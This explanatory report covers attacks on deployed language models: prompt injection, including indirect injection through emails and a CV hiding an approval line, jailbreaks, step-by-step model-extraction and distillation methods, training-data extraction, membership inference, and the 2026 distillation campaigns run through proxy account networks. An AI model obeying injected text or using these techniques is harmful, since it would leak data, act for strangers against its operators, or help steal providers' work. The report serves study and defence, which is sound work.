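# Security risks of widely deployed AI models: mass querying and manipulated behaviour

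## How deployed AI models are reached and what attackers want

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the organisation that built it can use. They may reach it through a chat app, a product with the model built in, or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send the model requests and receive its answers. Most of the attacks that matter today target large language models, which take in text and produce text. An attacker can break into the servers that run these models, or use the models' ordinary interface, either by sending many requests or by placing text where the model will process it.

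The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a standard vocabulary for the field on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They leave ordinary break-ins to conventional cybersecurity. The subject is people who exploit models, so it excludes models that break rules unprompted.

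### The path of a request

Suppose a wholesaler of kitchen equipment wants help with its inbox. It cannot train its own model, so it rents one from a provider and pays for what it uses. Its developers write a program around the model to create an email assistant that summarises incoming mail, looks up orders, drafts replies and sends the routine ones itself.

An employee at a wholesaler asks its AI assistant to go through the morning's mail and answer any questions about delivery dates. The assistant's software always combines such a request with other text before passing it to the model. The system prompt comes first. It contains the developers' standing instructions, which might tell the model to be polite and never to promise a refund. The employee's request comes next, followed by the emails and perhaps some rows from the order database or a page from the haulier's website. The software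 has to fetch this material because the model's training doesn't cover this morning's deliveries (engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation). The combined text is called the context, and the model produces its answer from it. The wholesaler's staff wrote some of the context, but anyone who knows the wholesaler's email address can add to it by sending an email.

The model then builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides each score by a setting called the temperature, exponentiates the results, scales them to add up to one, and draws a token at random with those probabilities. With only two candidates, scored 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% of the time at 0.5. The software then adds the chosen token to the context,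 and the process repeats.

A filter may check the request, the answer or both for harmful content before the text goes any further. The filter is often a second language model used as a classifier. Vassilev and colleagues consider such filters useful defences but warn that attackers can fool them too, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

A simple chatbot's work ends when its answer appears on a screen, but the email assistant is an agent, a model connected to tools it can use to act. When the model outputs a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox or an instruction to send a reply, the surrounding software carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This loop can repeat many times for a single request. Each search may bring in more text written by a stranger, and each email the assistant sends carries information out of the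 organisation.

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something in or get something out. For the email assistant, the inputs include the employee's request, incoming mail and fetched web pages. A less obvious input is the training data, which developers collect largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. The outputs include the answer and the tool calls, but also some that few users would notice. Some APIs return token probabilities along with the text, or let customers raise or lower the probability of a chosen token, and an attacker can learn more from a model with such an API than from one that returns only text. How long an answer takes and how much it costs can also reveal information.

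### Access without sight of the inside

Outsiders who use any of these points normally have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what the model does). A white-box attacker, by contrast, knows everything about the system. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which customers typically pay by the query and cannot see the model's architecture or parameters through the API. Zhao and colleagues think this secrecy gives some protection, but they also point out that a service must be widely accessible to be worth selling, which makes attacks easier. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they need only the interfaces that exist for normal use.

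Black-box access is also less limiting than the name suggests. Some developers publish their models' weights, and an attacker can work out a trick on one of those models and then try it on a closed model, where it sometimes works as well. An attacker targeting the wholesaler may have an even simpler option if they can find out which model the assistant uses. They can open an account with the same provider and practise on that model without the wholesaler seeing any of it.

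In conventional software, a vulnerability is a flaw in the code that lets someone do what the program's owner never meant to allow. A classic example is SQL injection, which exploits SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. A poorly written website builds its database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then make the database delete a whole table of users, as Willison (2022) illustrates in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. If the flaw is in a product that many organisations use, a public catalogue gives it an identifier so that everyone can refer to the same flaw, and the maker issues a patch, a change to the code that removes it. Developers prevent SQL injection by passing the username to the database separately from the command. The database can then never interpret the name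 as an instruction, writes David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

A language model's behaviour comes from training, so it has no faulty line of that sort for a programmer to find. Developers can train the model further, but they cannot yet reliably find and correct the weights that produced a bad answer. Because the software draws each token at random, the model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so passing a single test is weak evidence that it will refuse again. The wholesaler can make a web form reject any username that contains punctuation, but it cannot make its inbox reject sentences, and a customer can phrase any request in endlessly many ways. The model processes both instructions and data as text from which to predict the next token, which is why David C doubts that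 anyone will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

Modern cryptography often rests on proofs that a method is secure under stated conditions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no such proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, so engineers adopt many defences simply because they seem to work. A cleverer attack can show at any time that such a defence doesn't work.

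### Two routes in

One route of attack depends on the number of queries. An attacker learns almost nothing about the model from a single answer, but a very large collection of answers may be enough to train an imitation. Sending many queries also helps an attacker wear down a model's refusals or overload a service. The other route depends on the content that reaches the model. A single email can be enough if it contains the right text and the assistant opens it. The first route needs what Vassilev and colleagues call query access. The second usually needs what they call resource control, the ability to change a document or web page that the model will later take in. Planting text in training data also belongs to the second route, though they list it as a separate capability.

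This division is convenient but not exact. A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. It may be a single well-made message, but the attacker may have discarded hundreds of others before finding it. Planting text that manipulates a model can also take practice. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attempts, so he advises companies to log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still practising.

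Attacks by query came before attacks through content. Vassilev and colleagues credit the first demonstrations of model stealing to Florian Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 copied logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks from several online services by querying them. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was told to translate a text that contained an order to do something else. GPT-3 followed the order in the text, even when the instruction warned that the text might contain a trick. Willison saw that companies were already building products by joining users' text to a fixed prompt in this way, and the next day he proposed the name prompt injection, by analogy with SQL injection. Within days a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work, and strangers soon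 got it to recite its own instructions and make threats.

In those early cases, the person who typed the text also saw the result. With the email assistant they are different people, and the injection is indirect because it arrives in content the model processes for somebody else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve it.

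### What attackers want

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the property the attack violates (availability, integrity or privacy) and add a fourth category for attempts to get round restrictions on what a model may produce. Their privacy category covers both copying a model and stealing a customer's address. These attacks have different victims and call for different defences, so it makes sense to separate them, which gives five aims in total.

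Theft of the model mainly hurts the provider, which paid to train it. A rival that can reproduce the model's behaviour from its answers gets much of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. Theft of the system prompt hurts the wholesaler, which may have spent months refining it. In research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. That figure covers the most vulnerable combinations tested, not deployed products in general, but it is reason enough to keep passwords out of system prompts.

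Some attackers want to use the model's abilities for help that the developer has trained it to refuse, such as writing malicious code or giving instructions for a weapon. In this case the attacker is the user, and the harm falls on third parties.

Disrupting a service demands even less of an attacker, because attacks that increase a model's energy use and response time require only black-box access. An attacker can try to make the service slow or unavailable for others. Because providers charge by the token, a flood of long emails could also raise the wholesaler's bill, even if its assistant keeps running.

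Private data can leak from the model, which may have memorised names and phone numbers from its training data, or from the context. The context is more worrying for the wholesaler because it holds whatever customers have written and whatever the assistant has looked up.

Control of an agent is potentially the most serious of the five, and its severity depends mostly on the agent's tools. David C's rule for estimating the damage is to assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to those tools could do. A model that can only summarise mail can give a false summary, which is harmful if someone acts on it. The wholesaler's assistant can search the whole mailbox and send messages from the company's address, so by this rule its owners should plan as if any stranger who emails them could do the same.

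### Why scale matters

The wholesaler is fictional, but similar assistants are in use. OpenAI introduced personal agents called "dots" in September 2026. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes them as always-on agents that watch a user's connected email and calendar without waiting for a request, browse websites on their own cloud computers and, with permission, sign in to the user's accounts. They can also pay for purchases, though the user has to confirm each payment. OpenAI plans to give every dot its own email address, which would give strangers another way to send it text.

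At a briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them on paid plans. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of OpenAI's disclosures, gives 100 million weekly users for November 2023, so the number has grown twelvefold in about three years. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google counts a billion monthly users for its Gemini app and Meta more than a billion for Meta AI, and rightly cautions against comparing monthly counts with weekly ones. All of these figures come from the companies themselves. They cover people who use the apps and exclude API requests from products like the wholesaler's.

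Attackers can hide among this many users. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users sent just one message a week, which is a large underestimate, someone who sent a million queries that week to copy the model would account for less than 0.1% of the traffic. The provider also cannot simply block everything that looks odd. On the same assumption, a filter that wrongly stopped one message in 10,000 would turn away 120,000 innocent people a week.

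Vassilev and colleagues note that many applications rely on a small number of underlying models, so a weakness in one can reach a wide range of products and their users, while each product adds exposures of its own. A phrasing that gets past the wholesaler's rented model may well work against a law firm's or a hospital's assistant if they rent the same one. Responsibility for the defence is divided, because only the provider can retrain the model, while the wholesaler decides what its assistant may send and to whom.

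## Copying models and recovering data through queries

Anyone with an account can try to extract a deployed model's parameters (mostly weights), behaviour, or training data. News reports of a "stolen" model often don't specify which of these was taken. A company can copy most of a chatbot's useful behaviour without learning any of its weights. Researchers who recovered an entire layer of weights from a commercial model saw no immediate practical use for it.

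### Solving for the parameters

For the simplest models, stealing the parameters is school algebra. Take logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions such as whether a borrower will default. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability p. For an input x, with weights w and bias b, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b$$

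An attacker chooses x and reads p from the answer, so each query gives one linear equation in which only the weights w and the bias b are unknown. A model with d features has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all, as long as no equation follows from the others.

Suppose a service uses a logistic regression model with two features and secret parameters w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. An attacker sends the input (0, 0) and receives 0.622. The log-odds, ln(0.622/0.378), are about 0.5, which is the bias because both features are zero. The input (1, 0) returns 0.924, whose log-odds are about 2.5, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.378, whose log-odds are about −0.5, so the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. After these three queries, the attacker can compute any further prediction without querying or paying the service.

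In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and never more than 113, to copy yes-or-no models of this kind. At the prices Google then charged, each theft would have cost less than ten cents. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's live service, and copied a recogniser of handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The number of queries depends on the number of parameters, not on how much data the owner paid to collect.

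Neural networks are harder to copy because the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to search for a solution numerically. Tramèr and colleagues still copied a network with 2,225 parameters, using 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. The obvious countermeasure is to return only the predicted class, without its probability. When they tested this, the attack needed up to 100 times more queries but still worked.

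In many networks, doubling all the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out leaves every output unchanged. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that no number of queries can therefore reveal which of the many equivalent sets of weights the owner has. The best possible result is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output for every input. The researchers made such copies of two-layer networks, given very precise outputs, but also proved that copying can be infeasible in the worst case. One can build a small network that returns zero everywhere except in a tiny region of its input space. With ten inputs that each take 256 values, finding that region could take on the order of 10²⁴ queries. The proof rules out a practical method that works on every network, but it doesn't show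 that any particular product is safe, because nobody trains networks like that on purpose.

### One layer of a language model

Language models have far too many parameters for these methods. They also take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change a number slightly and see how the output changes. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems by extracting only the last layer. By that point, the model has condensed the context into a list of numbers. The list's length is called the model's hidden width and is usually a few thousand in large models. The last layer multiplies the list by a matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to produce a score for each token. Vocabularies are much larger than the hidden width; GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens.

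An attacker can work out the width from this mismatch in size. For example, a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two might produce the scores (1, 0, 1, 2) for one prompt and (0, 1, 1, −1) for another. Any other prompt must then produce a mixture of these two, such as (3, 2, 5, 4), which is three times the first plus twice the second. The rank of a collection of vectors is the largest number of them that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. However many score vectors the attacker collects from this model, their rank never exceeds two, which is the model's width.

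Real scores contain rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point at which further directions suddenly contribute almost nothing. Their estimate of the width was exact or off by one for five of the six open models they tested. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, they estimated 757, apparently because the model uses only 757 dimensions.

The same calculation also yields W, up to a linear transformation. The attacker can't determine that transformation from the scores, because mixing the columns of W together and undoing the mixing in the list of numbers that W multiplies would leave every score the same.

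No commercial API returned the full list of scores, but several returned the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise the score of any token, a setting called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues could use these two features together to recover the hidden scores a few at a time until they had the whole list. They did this with OpenAI's permission on models available on 1 January 2024.

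| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers took the complete layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards.

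OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Finlayson, Swayamdipta and Ren (2024), who had found the same weakness independently, saw no need for providers to change their practice. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they judged the weakness more useful than harmful because it lets customers notice when a provider has changed the model behind an API.

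Most commercial providers now show at most the log probability of the token the model produced, and no longer offer logit bias, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Ellis and colleagues could still recover some information about a model's architecture. They sampled so many random continuations of unusual prompts that the same large set of tokens appeared for every prompt, which gave them score vectors to compare. On 32 open models, their estimate of the width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. By also measuring response times, they could estimate the number of layers and parameters, with errors of around 53% for models with at least three billion parameters, provided the width estimate was good.

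For models with billions of parameters, this took more than 200 billion tokens. At an assumed price of a dollar per million tokens, 200 billion tokens would cost $200,000 and yield only a rough estimate. Carlini and colleagues had measured the same thing exactly on GPT-3.5 for a few hundred dollars. The restrictions made the attack much more expensive and less precise, but did not prevent it.

### Below the last layer

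Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that the obstacle is fundamental, because very different inner layers can produce identical outputs. In his toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in one inner matrix have no effect on any output. The share is this high because the inputs vary along only 8 of 64 possible directions. Inputs to a commercial model presumably vary along many more, so the figure can't be assumed to hold there. Khilar also gives an example that doesn't depend on the inputs. If a model contains two neurons that cancel each other out, nobody can detect them from its outputs.

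How much an attacker can recover also depends on their access to the model. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, recovered much of the structure of an inner layer, but they could send numbers directly into that layer and read its raw output. They tested this on small image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind today's large language models. They measured how the output curves as the input changes. Each neuron adds curvature along its own direction, and they separated these directions by comparing many mixtures of the curvatures.

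The researchers used 8,193 queries to recover the directions with an average alignment above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. When they replaced part of the classifier with one built from these directions, its top choice stayed the same more than 92% of the time. Rounding the outputs or adding noise protected the classifier only until the researchers changed the spacing of their measurements.

An ordinary API offers no such access. Hasan and Vassilev have in mind services that split a model into parts that outsiders can call separately. Even there, size would be a problem because the number of queries grows with the square of the layer's input width, which was 64 in their experiments. At a width of 4,096, one set of measurements would need about 34 million queries. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, consider complete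 recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, and nothing published since gives much reason to disagree.

### Training an imitation

A competitor rarely needs a model's weights, because it can imitate the model by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is adversarial when the teacher's provider hasn't agreed to it.

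The copier sends N prompts and stores the answers. Training then adjusts the student's parameters θ to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$ of the teacher's answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. If the student assigns the teacher's token a probability of 25%, that token adds 1.39 to the loss. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 100% it adds nothing. This is the ordinary way to train a language model, except that the teacher's answers replace text written by people.

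A student model learns more from each token when the teacher reveals its probabilities. Jagielski and colleagues use the more general form of the loss, the cross-entropy −Σ q log p, which compares the teacher's probability q with the student's probability p for every option. Suppose a teacher gives three options 90%, 9% and 1%. From text alone, the student usually sees only the most likely option. From the probabilities, it also learns that the second option is nine times as likely as the third. The copier can give the less likely options more weight in training by using a temperature setting like the one in the previous section. At a temperature of 2, the three probabilities become about 70%, 22% and 7%. Withholding probabilities therefore also makes distillation somewhat less efficient, but it does not affect distillation from text alone.

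Each additional answer helps a student model less than the one before. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard bound on how much worse a student does on new material than on the answers it trained on. With n independent answers, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many answers. The bound covers only the error from having too little data. If a student is too small to do what its teacher does, more answers will not close the gap.

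Diao and colleagues base a defence on removing this independence. A copier often spreads its queries over many accounts to avoid attention. The provider can use the same random draws to answer similar questions from different accounts. Each customer still receives normal answers, but someone with 50 accounts collects many near-duplicates. In the simplest version, the student learns no more from those 50 accounts than from one, and the bound is about seven times worse (the square root of 50) than if the answers were independent. In their experiments, students with seven or eight billion parameters did worse on mathematics and programming tests when their much larger teacher used the defence.

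### How good is the copy?

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging a copied model that people often confuse. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong. If the original answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, a copy can also get 90 right but miss ten different questions, so the two agree on only 80. A copy can even be more accurate than the original, as Zhao and colleagues report of one earlier imitation attack, but each of the original's mistakes that it corrects lowers its fidelity.

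A business that wants a cheap substitute cares about accuracy, but fidelity matters more to an attacker who wants to test attacks on the copy, because an attack that works on a faithful copy is more likely to work on the original.

High accuracy is easier to achieve than full fidelity, which training on a model's answers tends not to reach. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had the original training data and all the training settings, yet the best copy agreed with the original only 93.4% of the time. Jagielski and colleagues also draw on a proof that, for deep networks with random weights, the number of examples the usual learning methods need grows exponentially with depth. Trained networks are far from random and may be much easier to imitate, so the proof is better read as explaining why nobody can guarantee fidelity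 than as evidence that commercial models are safe from copying.

Recent experiments on copying language models use surprisingly few queries. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) train an open model with eight billion parameters (the student) to copy OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (the teacher), with budgets of 100 to 2,000 queries. Their software chooses questions on which the student is most uncertain and draws on the teacher's answers to create new ones. They then count how often the two models agree on medical, financial and legal tests.

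They contribute a defence that exploits this way of choosing questions. When an account looks like a copier's, the provider adds a remark to its answers that points towards a factual but useless topic, such as an obsolete medical theory. Each answer on that topic leads to similar ones, so the copier wastes part of its budget on them. The defence reduced agreement between the copy and the teacher by a modest 6.2% on average. It is less effective against a copier that doesn't use the teacher's answers to decide what to ask next, and splitting the work across sessions delays its effect.

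Agreement on a medical exam doesn't show that an eight-billion-parameter student has become a general substitute for GPT-4.1. Diao and colleagues also distinguish copying one skill from copying a model's general ability to follow instructions, which requires prompts from many fields and a much larger budget. They expect copiers to concentrate on a few valuable skills, and cite Anthropic's reports of campaigns aimed at reasoning, tool use and coding.

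### Why working and grades teach more than answers

A student model trained to copy another model can learn more from its reasoning traces, the text generated before each final answer, than from the answers alone. If the answer to a word problem is 42, it gives the student only a token or two to train on, and the student may learn to produce it through a shortcut that fails on the next problem. A reasoning trace might add 500 tokens, and so 500 terms to the loss, many of them concerning intermediate steps that carry over to other problems. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers now hide or summarise traces largely for this reason, and shows that outsiders could still recover them from models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

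A teacher can also grade several of the student's answers to a question, and training then makes the better ones more likely. One grade contains very little information (at most 3.3 bits for a mark out of ten), but it concerns the student's own work. A student that only imitates is trained only on text the teacher wrote, so it gets no direct correction for the kinds of mistake the teacher never makes. Grades are also short, which makes them cheap for a copier to collect.

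These arguments explain where the extra information comes from, but not how many plain answers would provide as much information as one trace or one grade. That number will vary with the task and with what the student can already do.

### Getting training data back

Copying a small model can also expose its training data. Tramèr and colleagues studied a face-recognition model trained on pictures of 40 people. Earlier researchers had reconstructed recognisable faces by querying such a model directly, which would have taken about 800,000 queries for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries and then worked on the copy, which required no further queries to the original.

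The more direct danger with language models is memorisation, the ability to reproduce passages from their training data word for word. Extraction means retrieving these passages through queries. An attacker who obtains a phone number this way must still check whether it is real, because a language model can just as easily generate a fake one that looks right. Researchers check outputs by searching for them in the training data or in a large collection of web text, and they count only matches as extracted data.

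Zhao and colleagues note that average rates of memorisation can look low even when some kinds of text are much more exposed. Rare or oddly formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers, is the most vulnerable. A plausible reason is that general patterns of language help a model predict a common phrase but not a phone number, which it can only reproduce by memorising it. The risk therefore falls mainly on details that identify people. In the research that Zhao and colleagues survey, larger models also revealed more of their training data.

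Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted gigabytes of training data from open models using existing techniques. ChatGPT at first seemed much safer because its developers had trained it to behave as an assistant, and an assistant seldom recites web pages. The researchers then found a way to make it stop responding like a chatbot, and it emitted training data at 150 times the normal rate. The assistant training had hidden the memorised text without removing it from the model's weights.

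OpenAI has long since replaced that version of ChatGPT, so the rate is no guide to current models. The result is still relevant to testing, because a developer who sees no private data in a chatbot's answers to ordinary questions may have learned little about what the model has memorised.

Some personal data recovered from a model was never in its training set. Panfilov and colleagues recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, from 315,320 hidden reasoning traces. Developers had published the traces in encrypted form along with records of their sessions, apparently unaware of what the traces contained. Some of the personal information did not appear in anything the user had typed.

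### Testing whether a text was in the training set

Membership inference is narrower than extraction. The attacker already has a text and wants to know whether the developers trained the model on it. The answer alone can reveal sensitive information. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, showing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Writers who suspect that a company trained a model on their books also have a reason to use this test.

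The simplest version uses the loss from the distillation formula. Training lowers a model's loss on its training texts, so an unusually low loss suggests that a text was among them. But a nursery rhyme or a standard legal clause has a low loss in any competent model. A better test subtracts the loss of a second model that was not trained on the text. Jagielski and colleagues note that a copy of the original model also helps with this test if it closely reproduces the original's confidence in its predictions.

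Weak signals that a text was in the training set are unreliable when most of the texts tested were not. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts were in the training set, and a test detects 30% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 30 texts correctly and 99 wrongly, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged texts were in the training set. The choice of comparison texts can also make a study's results misleading. If all the known training texts are old web pages and all the others are recent, a test may score well just by distinguishing old text from new.

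Providers have made the test harder, perhaps unintentionally. To compute the loss, an outsider needs the model's probabilities for a text they choose. Carlini and colleagues mention that OpenAI's API once returned probabilities for tokens in both the prompt and the answer, and that OpenAI later removed the option. Someone who sees only generated text has to rely on indirect evidence, for example by giving the model the opening of a passage and checking how closely its continuation follows the original.

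## The distillation campaigns of 2026 and how providers detect them

During 2026, American AI companies repeatedly accused Chinese competitors of collecting their models' answers in bulk, without permission, to train their own models. Three US security agencies made similar accusations in September. Almost all the figures come from companies that say they were targeted, and outsiders have had little chance to check them. Even so, the figures are the best available record of mass querying outside a laboratory.

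According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, distillation is uncontroversial when the provider agrees to it, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that unauthorised copying often breaks the developer's terms of use. It also worries that a copy may have the original's abilities without its safety measures.

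### The accusations in order

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000.

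DeepSeek's requests to Claude illustrate what a copier wants. Some asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, so that the grades could serve as rewards for training another model. Others asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces a substitute for the reasoning traces that providers hide. DeepSeek also asked for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

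MiniMax's campaign focused on coding and tool use. Anthropic discovered it while it was still running and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, of running a distillation campaign. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic alleged that the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

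On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also make the much stronger claim that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

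Two days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the largest accusation so far, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports over 23 million exchanges for Moonshot in the same months, and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports more than 12 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

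These three totals come to over 186 million exchanges. This sum excludes the 28.8 million from June because the two periods for Alibaba overlap and some exchanges may appear in both counts. DeepSeek's apparent growth from 150,000 exchanges to 12 million may also be misleading, since the later figure seems to reflect a different way of working.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly stopped relying on prompts written in bulk and instead forwarded live requests from their own customers to Claude, passed Claude's answers off as their own and kept them for training. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* describes one case in which Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One user of Moonshot's Kimi chatbot uploaded material from hundreds of surveillance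 cameras, some of them outside Chinese military facilities, and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. The user probably expected Moonshot to handle the request, but Moonshot sent it to an American company.

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a smaller and more specialised campaign. It targeted "protected reasoning", OpenAI's name for the reasoning traces it withholds from customers. The activity began at a low level in early July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, all following one extraction pattern. OpenAI then found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026), and had shut the campaign down by 28 July.

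OpenAI linked a core group of these users to Moonshot but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to the same operation. It also didn't say how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded, so they may have yielded far fewer traces.

Business Today suggests that Moonshot may have used the results to train its Kimi K3 model. Most of the activity probably came too late for that, because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the big spike. Only the low-volume requests of early July could have contributed to the model as first released.

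### Hiding in a crowd of accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory has to use an intermediary, such as a proxy service. The three agencies say the grey market calls these services "transfer stations". The operator controls a large pool of accounts and sells access to it. The copier's software sends each query to the proxy, which forwards it to the provider from one of the accounts and returns the answer. When the provider bans an account, the operator replaces it.

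Anthropic found one such network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts running at the same time. Its operator mixed the copiers' queries with those of unrelated customers, which made the accounts look more normal. A laboratory using 20,000 accounts could send a million queries a day with only 50 from each. Some networks also spread their traffic over cloud platforms that resell the same models, so no single company sees all of it. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic also accused MiniMax of using an undisclosed shell company to run its own proxy service selling access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

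Limiting how much any one account can do, the obvious defence, may fail because the alleged number of exchanges per account is low on average.

| Accused | Accuser and date | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Anthropic, February | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, June | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | about 1,150 |
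| Alibaba | Anthropic, September | over 151 million | over 3,500 | about 43,000 |
| Moonshot (forwarded customer requests, ten days) | Anthropic, September | nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |
| People linked to Moonshot, and others | OpenAI, September | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 4 |

These averages are rough and cover periods ranging from two days to three months. OpenAI's row includes only requests that matched the extraction pattern, so the same users may have sent many others. Even so, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 10,000, and it's hard to think of one limit that would deal with both.

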